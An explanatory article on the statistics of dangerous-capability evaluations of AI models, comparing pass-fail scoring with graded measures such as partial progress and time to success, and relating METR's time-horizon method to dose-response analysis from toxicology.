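# Graded and pass-fail measures in evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

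## What these evaluations record and the terms needed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, or help a person do something, that could lead to severe harm. Most of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research that runs with little human supervision. The systems tested are language models, which either answer questions directly or work as *agents*, meaning that software connects them to tools such as a command line so they can act over many steps. What a system can do differs from what it tends to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user with a harmful task, which makes it dangerous even though it does what its user wants.

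Developers run many of these evaluations themselves before they release a model. They also invite outside evaluators, who often get days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, for instance, gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) accept a longer norm of at least 20 business days for most kinds of risk. The European Commission notes that this part of the Code applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A short window leaves little time to repeat a test, and evaluators who run a test only once may miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive).

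A score from such a test means little without a comparison, often with an earlier model's score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, calls this a relative capability assessment. Developers check, for example, whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) than a model they already consider safe enough to release. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, none of its scores on the relevant benchmarks exceeds the reference model's by more than "a negligible margin of error". The developer then need not bring in outside evaluators for that risk. Whether a margin is negligible depends on how much scores vary between runs. A comparison can also add work under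 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

Evaluators also compare models with a fixed threshold. Developers' safety frameworks name capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, usually in words. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Tests don't directly measure whether help is significant, so evaluators must choose a task, a measure and a number to represent it. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the performance of human experts as one possible threshold. The precision evaluators need depends on how far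 the model is from the threshold. If a model is far below it, the Forum reasons, even a large measurement error would not put the model near it. Close to the threshold, a small rise in the score could be real progress towards the dangerous capability.

### One attempt and its possible records

Suppose evaluators place an agent in a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and instruct it to copy a file from a protected server. They divide the task into eight steps, from finding the machines on the network to copying the file. They also set a *token budget* of 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is the most text the agent may process and produce in one attempt. The agent completes five steps in the first 900,000 tokens, then fails to obtain an administrator's password and keeps trying until the budget runs out. On a second attempt, it finds the password in a settings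 file and copies the target file after 1.4 million tokens.

| Record | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Pass |
| Steps completed | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Score, with double weight for the last three steps | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Tokens to success | No success within 2 million | 1.4 million |
| Minutes to success | No success within 72 | 50 |

The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that meet a fixed success criterion. Here it is one in two. The other rows of the table hold *graded measures*, which are outcomes with more than two possible values. *Partial progress* is how far an attempt got, counted in steps or milestones, whether or not it succeeded. *Time to completion* is how long the tested system or person took to succeed, measured in clock time, tokens, calls (requests to the model) or days. It has a value only for successful attempts.

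An agent that never got past the first step would earn the same "fail" as the agent that completed five. Graded records preserve that difference, but they depend on how the evaluators divide the task into steps. If the evaluators had split the password step into three, the first attempt would have completed 5 steps of 10 instead of 5 of 8, even though the agent did nothing different. An agent might also reach the file by a route that nobody foresaw, in which case it would succeed with a low step count.

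Sometimes the one who attempts the task is a person with an AI assistant. The quantity of interest is then *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with AI assistance than without it. The usual design, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, is a controlled trial in which one group uses the model, another has only other resources such as web search, and evaluators take the difference between the groups. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio:

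U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H that of people without it. If 5% of the control group and 10% of the assisted group pass, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, because otherwise a person who merely passes on the model's answer looks like a person whom the model has helped.

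If nobody in the control group passes, H is zero and the ratio U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues read this as a sign that the AI has made something newly possible, which deserves the closest scrutiny. But when the pass mark is hard to reach and the control group is small, H can also be zero by chance. Counting completed steps instead would probably keep H above zero, since most people complete at least the first step of a task.

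### Three clocks

The word "time" has three meanings in this literature, and writers do not always indicate which one they intend.

*Human time* is how long a skilled person needs for a task. It serves as a measure of the task's difficulty and doesn't depend on which model attempts it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses this measure. For most tasks, METR pays specialists to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the tasks, so human time also contains measurement error.

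The time an AI takes applies to a particular attempt. Measured in minutes, it depends partly on the computers running the model. METR does not report how long agents take, because the figure varies greatly with the company serving the model and the exact setup. Counting tokens avoids the dependence on server speed, but tokens are still an imperfect unit for comparing models, since one model may write at length before each action and another hardly at all.

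A participant's calendar time is the number of days or weeks from the start of the trial to success. A participant in a biology trial might work four hours a day and wait overnight for cells to grow, so success on day nine might take perhaps thirty hours of work. Lab opening hours, deliveries and illness also affect calendar time, and an AI assistant cannot shorten an overnight wait.

A *time horizon* is the human time of tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, which is 50% unless the writer gives another. METR finds it by fitting a curve for the probability of success against human time. The result is in hours, but it summarizes pass-or-fail results. METR warns that a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The time horizon also does not measure how quickly the agent succeeds. If a skilled person needs six hours for the network task above,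 the agent's first attempt enters the calculation as "six hours, failure" and its second as "six hours, success". The calculation leaves out the five steps of the first attempt and the 50 minutes of the second.

Pharmacologists and toxicologists fit similar curves. A *dose-response curve* gives the probability of a response at each dose, and the *median effective dose*, or ED50, is the dose at which half the subjects respond. In a time horizon, human time replaces the dose.

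### Survival curves, hazards and censoring

Statisticians have a separate set of tools for data on how long something takes to happen. Many of the terms come from medicine, where the event of interest is often death, so discussions of software agents also use the word "survival". In an invented example that can illustrate all the terms, an agent makes ten attempts at the network task, each with a budget of 2 million tokens. Six succeed, after 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 million tokens. The other four reach the limit without success.

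The *survival curve* is the probability that the event has not yet happened by time t. If T is the time of the event,

S(t) = P(T > t).

When success is the event, the curve starts at 1. It is 0.7 at 1 million tokens, because seven of the ten attempts have not yet succeeded, and 0.4 at 2 million. The pass rate under a given budget corresponds to a single point on the curve. At 2 million tokens, it is one minus 0.4, or 60%.

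The *hazard* is the rate at which the event happens at a given time among those for whom it has not happened yet. Between 0.5 and 1 million tokens, two of the nine attempts still running succeed, or 22%. Between 1.5 and 2 million, two of six succeed, or 33%. The number of successes is the same in both intervals, but the hazard is higher in the later one because fewer attempts are left. Formally, the hazard is what this proportion, divided by the length of the interval, approaches as the interval shrinks:

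h(t) = lim(Δ→0) P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ.

*Right-censoring* means knowing only that the event had not happened when observation stopped. The four unsuccessful attempts are right-censored at 2 million tokens, and might have succeeded at 2.1 million or never. The six successes took 1.13 million tokens on average, but that figure excludes the attempts that went worst. The *restricted mean survival time* (RMST) uses all ten attempts. It is the average time to the event counted up to a fixed limit, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. Each censored attempt counts as the full 2 million, so the RMST is 1.48 million tokens. This result does not depend on what would have happened after the budget ran out.

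Suppose an operator stops one attempt at 1.1 million tokens because the agent has typed the same useless command a hundred times. Standard methods assume that an attempt stopped early had the same prospects as those that continued, but this one clearly had worse prospects. This is *informative censoring*, which means that the timing of the censoring is related to when, or whether, the event would have happened. Setting the same budget in advance for every attempt at the task does not by itself cause this problem.

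"Survival" is used in two ways in the literature, so two curves that look alike can have opposite meanings. In the example, the event is success, so an attempt survives until it succeeds, and a more capable model has a lower curve. In other papers, the event is failure, such as a mistake from which the agent cannot recover. The agent then survives until it fails, so a more capable model has a higher curve, and surviving to the end of the task is success. The censored attempts in this case are the successful ones, because nobody saw how much longer the agent could have continued without failing.

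### Three meanings of "stable"

In one sense, a measure is stable if it changes little when evaluators repeat the test with the same model, tasks, prompts and budget. Some change is normal because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An agent that passes six out of ten attempts today may pass four tomorrow. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines reproducibility similarly, as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

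The result may also change little when analysts vary the analysis. They use the same recorded attempts but fit another curve, weight the steps differently, or change how they treat unfinished attempts. The ten attempts above averaged 1.13 million or 1.48 million tokens, depending only on how the analyst treated four of them.

The remaining sense concerns the order of the models. If one model passes 60% of its attempts and another 45%, and a repeat gives 50% and 35%, both scores have dropped by ten points but the ranking is the same. If the scores are 60% and 58%, a three-point change in one of them can reverse the ranking. Rankings can also be compared before and after a change of analysis. A stable ranking may be enough to judge whether a new model exceeds its predecessor. It is not enough to judge whether a model meets a numerical threshold, because a ten-point shift in every model's score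 preserves the ranking but can move a model across the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends several runs with varied prompts to check that a result does not depend on one choice of words. But a measure is not necessarily unstable because its result changes when the test does. If an agent succeeds more often with twice the token budget, for example, it may be able to do more with more tokens.

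A bad test can also easily be stable in any of these senses. On a task that no model can do, the pass rate is zero on every repetition and under every analysis, and the models are always tied. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants benchmarks that still distinguish between models of different ability. Likewise, stability counts in a graded measure's favour only if its values also differ between models of different ability.

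## How much information a pass mark discards

A pass rate ignores how far a failed attempt got, so evaluators who rely on it need more attempts to notice that a model has improved. Statisticians calculate how many more using *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If each of n independent attempts carries information I, the best estimate has a variance of about 1/(nI). A pass-fail record that keeps half the information in a graded record therefore needs twice as many attempts for the same precision.

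When a result has only two values, the information about a quantity θ depends on the probability of passing, p, and on how quickly p changes with θ:

I = (dp/dθ)² / [p(1 − p)].

The answer for partial progress turns out to be nearly the reverse of the answer for time to completion.

### A progress score with a pass mark

Suppose every attempt yields a progress score, and one model's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Assume that when the model improves, μ rises and σ stays the same. An attempt passes if its score reaches k. The distance from the mean to the pass mark, in standard deviations, is c = (k − μ)/σ. The probability of passing is 1 − Φ(c), where Φ(c) is the share of a standard normal distribution below c.

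Each full score carries information 1/σ² about μ. If μ rises a little, the probability of passing rises at the rate φ(c)/σ, where φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. Putting that rate into the formula for I and dividing by 1/σ² gives the share of the information that pass or fail keeps:

φ(c)² / [Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))].

At a pass rate of 50%, c is zero and the share is 2/π, or about 64%. It falls to 34% at a pass rate of 10% and to 7% at 1%, because few attempts score near a distant pass mark, so a small improvement moves few of them past it. To match 100 graded attempts, evaluators need 157 pass-fail attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 292 at 10% and 1,394 at 1%. An outside evaluator with a few days of access might be able to run 100 attempts at a long task, but probably not 1,400.

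Parts of this result are old. The psychologist Jacob Cohen showed in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) that, when testing for a correlation between two normally distributed variables, splitting one at its mean loses as much statistical power (the chance of detecting a real relationship) as discarding 38% of the cases. Splitting both loses as much as discarding 60%. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) derives the fraction 2/π for a threshold at the mean. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020), which concerns estimates of how common a disease is, likewise finds the largest losses where prevalence is close to 0% or 100%.

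*Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* measures the loss by how many more people a trial needs. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need 526 people per group if they compare average scores. They need about 60% more if they compare pass rates, even with the pass mark in the best possible place, midway between the two averages. The same calculation applies to two AI models. If the older one passes 1% of its attempts and the newer one scores half a standard deviation higher on average, the newer one passes 3.4%. Evaluators then need about 85 attempts per model to detect the difference from scores, and roughly 780 from pass rates.

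The formula is symmetrical, so pass or fail also keeps only 34% when 90% of attempts pass. That makes sense for an exam with room above the pass mark, such as 60 points out of 100. In the example of the simulated company network, though, copying the file is the last step, so every successful attempt has the same score. A score with such a ceiling carries the fraction

Φ(c) − cφ(c) + φ(c)² / [1 − Φ(c)]

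of the information in an open-ended score. Compared with a score that stops at success, pass or fail keeps 35% of the information at a pass rate of 10% but 95% at a pass rate of 90%. Counting steps adds little once most attempts complete all of them.

The loss also depends on what evaluators want to estimate. The figures so far are for estimating a shift in the mean when the spread is already known. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* notes that the result changes strongly if the spread is the unknown quantity. A pass mark at the mean gives no information about the spread, because half of the attempts pass however widely the scores scatter. If evaluators want the pass rate itself, and would otherwise estimate both mean and spread from the scores, pass-fail results keep 62% of the information at a pass rate of 10% and 27% at 1%. At 1%, pass-fail measurement therefore needs just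 under four times as many attempts as graded scoring, compared with fourteen times for a shift in the mean with known spread.

### Time to success under a fixed budget

Now suppose the evaluators record when each attempt succeeds. Assume that success has a constant hazard rate λ while an attempt runs, and that every attempt ends by the budget limit τ. The probability of success within the budget is then p = 1 − e^(−λτ).

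If d attempts succeed and all attempts together run for a total of W, the likelihood of the data is λ^d e^(−λW). Each attempt then carries information p/λ² about the rate. For the pass-fail record, p changes with λ at the rate τe^(−λτ), so each attempt carries τ²e^(−λτ)/p. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the share that pass or fail keeps:

(λτ)² e^(−λτ) / p².

A pass-fail result keeps 99.9% of the information at a success rate of 10%, 96% at 50%, 65% at 90% and 22% at 99%. Recording completion times adds almost nothing when successes are rare, because the few successes are spread nearly evenly across the time budget whatever the model's rate. If one model succeeds in 1% of attempts and another works twice as fast, the second succeeds in 2%, but the median successful attempt for both finishes about halfway through the budget. If the slower model instead succeeds in 99% of attempts,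 the faster one succeeds in 99.99%. Evaluators would need thousands of attempts to see that difference, but the faster model's median time is half as long.

The table shows the share of a graded score's information that a pass-fail result keeps. The number in brackets is how many pass-fail attempts provide as much information as 100 graded ones.

| Pass rate | Compared with an open-ended score | Compared with a score that stops at success | Compared with time to success |
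|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% (1,394) | 7% (1,392) | over 99.9% (100) |
| 10% | 34% (292) | 35% (287) | 99.9% (100) |
| 50% | 64% (157) | 78% (129) | 96% (104) |
| 90% | 34% (292) | 95% (105) | 65% (153) |
| 99% | 7% (1,394) | 99% (101) | 22% (462) |

Recording partial progress helps most when successes are rare, and recording time helps most when they are common. Evaluators who don't know in advance how well a model will do can log both.

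A constant rate is a strong assumption. If an agent finishes seven attempts in ten almost immediately and will never finish the other three, the best-fitting constant rate is seven successes in three full budgets, which implies a pass rate of 90%. The pass-fail record would have given the correct rate of 70%. Kaplan-Meier curves, which estimate a survival curve without assuming a particular rate, avoid this error but lose some of the precision that the constant rate provided.

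The formula also compares the two records at the same limit. Yadav, Routman and Foong (2026), in *The Cost of Binarizing Survival Outcomes in Clinical Prognostic Modeling*, found a larger loss of information than the formula would predict. They studied predictors of survival in 2,994 patients with head and neck cancer, a third of whom died during follow-up. One analysis used only whether a patient was alive after two years, and the other used survival times. The analysis of survival times identified smoking history and overall cancer stage as predictors, which the two-year analysis missed. It also ranked 80% of pairs of patients correctly by survival, compared with 77% for the two-year analysis. In a second group of 763 patients, the figures were 73% and 65%.

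The analysis of times also included patients whose follow-up ended before two years, but this explains little of the gain. When Yadav and colleagues left those patients out, their method still found eight of its nine predictors in the larger group. The gain more likely comes from deaths after two years, which the two-year record ignores, although the two analyses also used different scoring rules. Evaluations of agents would lose information in the same way. If half of the attempts succeed within 2 million tokens and the evaluators record only which had succeeded by 1 million, they keep 58% of the information, not 96%.

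### The dispute over cut-offs

Statisticians call cutting a numerical variable in two *dichotomising*, and many detest it. Senn (2003), a clinical trials statistician, urged trial researchers to take measurement as seriously as physicists do. More recently, he, Frank Harrell and Erik examined 21,435 randomised trials, 66% of which had a two-valued outcome. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) reports that these trials were larger on average than trials with a numerical outcome, but had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The three conclude that researchers recruit more people to make up for a two-valued outcome, but not enough. The comparison alone can't establish the cause, since the two groups of trials may have studied different diseases and treatments, and some outcomes, such as death, have only two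 values anyway.

Splitting a variable into two categories also makes it less reliable, meaning that repeated measurements, such as repeated runs of an evaluation, agree less well. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* cites this as one reason that relationships between variables then look weaker than they are.

The choice of pass mark can also bias results. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) warn that using the data to choose an "optimal" cut-point leads to serious bias. Their paper is about variables used to predict an outcome, not outcomes themselves, but evaluators could make a similar mistake. If they try several pass marks and keep the one that best separates two models, they will exaggerate the difference between the models.

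Researchers still dichotomize graded measures despite these problems. *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization* (DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci, 2009) examines why, and whether their reasons hold up. Iacobucci, Posavac, Kardes and colleagues (2014) mention easier analysis and clearer communication, and *Some benefits of dichotomization in psychiatric and criminological research* (Farrington and Loeber, 2000) defends the practice in fields that rely heavily on correlation coefficients. People also argue that the decision itself has only two options, since a doctor either treats a patient or does not, and a developer either adds a safeguard or does not. A commenter on Erik's post replied that a track coach also has to select runners or leave them out, yet nobody makes her a stopwatch that reads only "fast" and "slow". The coach can apply her cut-off after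 she has measured the times.

*Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, makes a more serious argument for thresholds that doctors fix in advance. It argues that with few events, a continuous model needs assumptions about the shape of relationships that the data cannot support. This is a problem for the derivation above, where graded scores have their greatest advantage at a pass rate of 1%. In 100 attempts at that rate, evaluators will see one success on average, and more than a third of the time they will see none. With so few successes, they can't check whether the upper end of the score distribution looks like a bell curve. If they use the scores to estimate the pass rate, much of the apparent precision comes from assuming that it does.

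Sometimes the cut-off is also closer to what people care about than the average. *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?* (Abugov, Clark and colleagues, 2023) cautions against dichotomising, but it defines a treatment's benefit as the difference between two averages, which can miss a change in spread. A commenter called Mathias gave Erik the example of two groups with the same mean, one with twice the standard deviation of the other. If the cut-off is half the narrower group's standard deviation below the mean, 31% of the narrower group and 40% of the wider group fall below it. Erik agreed that a test of averages would miss this, and said that whether to call the difference in proportions spurious is partly a matter of opinion.

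An evaluator who compares only average scores on a test of dangerous capabilities can miss a large difference in how often two models succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds if it scores at least 80 points, and both models' scores are normally distributed with an average of 50. If the first model has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has one of 20, the first succeeds about once in 740 attempts and the second about once in 15.

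Evaluators can use the scores and still report a pass rate. In medicine, Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020), in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*, describe the *augmented binary method*, which uses the underlying measurements to estimate more precisely the share of patients who meet the criterion. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to adding over 30% more patients. Evaluators could similarly use step counts to narrow a pass rate's margin of error, provided that the statistical model connecting the two fits the data.

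### When a step score does worse

The derivation assumes that progress and success depend on the same underlying ability, which may not be true. Suppose model A completes five steps of the network task in every attempt but never obtains the administrator's password. Model B stops after three steps in nine attempts out of ten and copies the file in the tenth. A averages 5 steps and B averages 3.5, but A's pass rate is zero and B's is 10%. If the evaluators want to know which model can steal the file, the step count ranks the models in the wrong order, and running more attempts will increase the evaluators' confidence in that ranking.

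Weighting the steps could correct the ranking, but only if the evaluators knew the right weights. B overtakes A once each of the last three steps counts for more than six times as much as an early one. Evaluators can't tell from the attempts whether six is too high or too low. The ranking can therefore change with the weights analysts choose, even if the scores barely change when evaluators repeat the test.

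A count of completed steps can also carry little more information than pass or fail when the steps differ greatly in difficulty. If nearly every attempt stops at the password, and nearly every attempt that gets past it goes on to copy the file, almost all attempts get one of two counts, and dividing the easy steps more finely won't help.

Sometimes a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, but a person or another language model has to judge how far a failed attempt got. The grader's random errors add to the spread of the scores. At a pass rate of 50%, the score is still more informative than an error-free pass-fail result if the standard deviation of the grader's errors is less than 0.76 times that of the true scores. The limit rises to 1.4 times at a pass rate of 10% and to 3.6 times at 1%, so a graded score can be more informative even with a very noisy grader when successes are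 rare. Consistent errors are worse because repeating the attempts doesn't remove them. If a grader gives extra credit for long and confident reports, models that write them gain in every attempt.

A progress score may also be only loosely related to success. Suppose an improvement of one standard deviation in the ability that decides success raises the progress score by r standard deviations. The score then keeps r² of the information about that ability. It is more informative than a pass-fail result if r exceeds 0.80 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.59 at 10% or 0.27 at 1%. Even loosely related steps can help with a very hard task, as long as nothing other than that ability makes one model score higher than another. Evaluators can check the relationship by seeing whether, among models that sometimes succeed, those that complete more steps also pass more often.

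### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Language model researchers had a similar dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues described these *emergent abilities* in 2022. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance, but performance rises sharply above a certain size. If a dangerous capability emerged this way, a pass rate near zero would give little warning of what the next model could do.

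In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities look sudden, while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change. For example, if all ten tokens of an answer must match exactly, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, produces the whole answer 0.1% of the time. This rises to 3% at a probability of 0.7 and 35% at 0.9. Under this scoring, steady improvement on single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by a leap.

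Later experiments showed that this explanation does not cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability a model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score (the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer). All three measures stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss (its error in predicting its training text) fell below a certain level, and then improved.

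*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined a different pattern, in which results across training runs fall into two clusters, one good and one bad. The researchers tested whether exact-match scoring created the clusters by replacing it with a continuous error score, the worst loss on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained for models that add numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a language experiment with 80 random seeds in which continuous measures sometimes revealed a cluster of poor results that accuracy had hidden. It also reports a re-analysis of several thousand models on twelve benchmarks, which found gradual improvement and no sharp transition on any benchmark.

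*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sudden emergence of capabilities as contested. The evidence suggests that all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. A graded measure may give evaluators earlier warning of a capability, though it can't guarantee that warning.

### Signal and noise in benchmark scores

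In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much continuous scoring helps in practice, using 30 benchmarks and hundreds of language models, most of them small. Their *signal* is the largest difference between the scores of any two comparable models, divided by the average score. Their *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (versions saved at the end of training), also divided by the average. A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio separates models by much more than their scores fluctuate.

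The researchers then replaced each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy or exact match, with *bits-per-byte*. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the length of the answer. If that probability rises slightly, the score improves, even if the model would still have written a wrong answer.

To see whether the better ratio had practical value, they also calculated *decision accuracy*. Developers often train small models on different datasets to decide which dataset to use for a large one. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of datasets that small and large models put in the same order, so guessing would give 50%. These are some of the results, with the usual score first and bits-per-byte second:

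| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 21.0 → 64.6 | 93% → 93% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% |
| Average over all 30 tasks | 10.0 → 31.5 | 77% → 84% |

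The usual score ranked datasets no better than chance on the two mathematics benchmarks. The gains were largest on tasks that small models could hardly do, which fits the derivation for partial progress. The usual score already worked well on ARC Easy, and a threefold rise in the ratio changed no decisions there. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of all the benchmarks.

Bits-per-byte did less well when Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters. It reduced the prediction error on 73% of the benchmarks, but raised it from 8% to 28% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and from 4% to 19% on the quiz benchmark Jeopardy. A measure that ranks models well may therefore still predict their scores badly, which matters when evaluators compare a model's score with a fixed threshold.

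Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can draw only limited conclusions from these results, for two reasons. First, the noise comes from changes in the model between checkpoints, not from variation between repeated attempts by one finished model. Second, bits-per-byte requires a reference answer and access to the model's probabilities. An agent can break into a network by many routes, so no single text is the correct answer, and evaluators have to score steps or milestones instead.

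Heineman and colleagues also ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio. The best 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than the full benchmark, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6%. Half of the 20 subjects in which earlier researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Evaluators could likewise drop uninformative steps from a progress score. They should choose which steps to keep using models other than the ones they want to compare, because otherwise they risk the kind of bias that Royston and colleagues found in cut-points chosen from the data.

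## Threshold methods from dose-response analysis

A pass-fail result is most informative about a model's ability when about half of the attempts pass. Evaluators can rarely arrange that on a single dangerous task, but they can set tasks of varying difficulty and look for the level at which a model succeeds half the time. Toxicologists developed the statistics for this in the 1930s, because their experiments often showed only whether an insect had died.

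### Tolerances and the median effective dose

*Probit Analysis* (Finney, 1952) illustrates the idea with a deliberately absurd experiment in which researchers compare unknown weights by dropping them on rats. If they drop every weight from the same height, they can't distinguish between two weights that kill no rats, or between two that kill every rat. For each weight, they have to try several heights and find the one at which it kills half the rats. An AI benchmark of uniform difficulty has the same problem, since weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near 100%.

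The theory starts with the individual animal. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, assumed that for each insect there is a smallest dose that is just enough to kill it. Finney calls this dose the insect's *tolerance*. Tolerances vary, so a dose d kills the share of insects whose tolerance is d or lower:

P(d) = F(ln d),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the logarithms of the tolerances. A curve for a yes-or-no response therefore reflects differences in individual susceptibility, as Lutz, Lutz and Andersen explain in *Dose-Incidence Relationships Derived from Superposition of Distributions of Individual Susceptibility*. The ED50 is the median tolerance.

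Bliss used the logarithm of the dose because tolerances measured in raw doses usually have a long upper tail, caused by a few very tolerant insects. On the log scale, tolerances were close to normally distributed in most cases researchers had tested. He converted each death rate into a number of standard deviations from the median. If 38 of 40 beetles die, for example, the death rate is 95%, and 95% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Bliss added 5 to avoid negative numbers and called the result, 6.645, a *probit*. A death rate of 50% has a probit of 5. When researchers plot probits against log doses, the points should fall on a straight line, and the ED50 is the dose at which the line crosses 5. The more similar the insects' tolerances, the steeper the line.

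Many researchers now use a logistic curve instead of a normal one:

P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln d − ln ED50))).

This is the *logit* version of the method, and β measures the steepness of the curve. Bliss thought experiments could not distinguish the two shapes at death rates between 15% and 85%.

When researchers fit the line, they give less weight to batches of insects with death rates near 0% or 100%. Bliss weighted each batch by the number of insects times φ²/[p(1 − p)], where p is the death rate and φ is the height of the normal curve at the corresponding point. The factor φ²/[p(1 − p)] is also the share of a graded score's information that a pass mark keeps. A batch with 95% deaths counts about a third as much as an equally large batch with 50%. Researchers can therefore limit the loss of information by choosing doses near the ED50.

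Finney still preferred a quantitative response whenever one was available, and wrote that some assays usefully measure how long an effect takes to appear. His probit methods were chiefly for responses, such as death, that he thought could not be graded.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, applied a very similar curve to AI agents. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a skilled person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. They rated the tasks using more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks they had only researchers'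 estimates.

Kwa and colleagues had each model attempt each task about eight times and recorded every attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a continuous score, which they converted using a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

They then fitted the following curve to each model's results:

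p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. A large β means that the success rate drops quickly as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of n similar tasks is weighted by 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the result.

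METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of 228 tasks. METR now runs each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. As in Bliss's method, results near 50% contribute most to the estimate of the curve's midpoint. For a model with a time horizon of several hours, those results come from the long tasks, where human times are least certain.

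### Human time as the dose

Kwa and colleagues credit their method to *item response theory*, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. The comparison with toxicology is an inference from the equations, not a claim on which METR's method rests. But the correspondence is exact. The probability that a model fails is

1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln t − ln h))),

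which is the logistic dose-response curve with human time as the dose and h as the ED50.

| Dose-response analysis | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Dose | Human time of the task |
| Response, such as death | Failure |
| Dose at which 50% respond (ED50) | 50% time horizon |
| Dose at which 20% respond (ED20) | 80% time horizon |
| Steepness of the curve | β |

Finney already included a mental test in his list of possible stimuli, along with vitamins, drugs and physical forces. The logarithm also has some support in the AI data. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty only from which models passed each task, and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Logs therefore make the data simpler, which is much the same reason Bliss had for using them.

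The time horizon for any probability of success p follows from h and β:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

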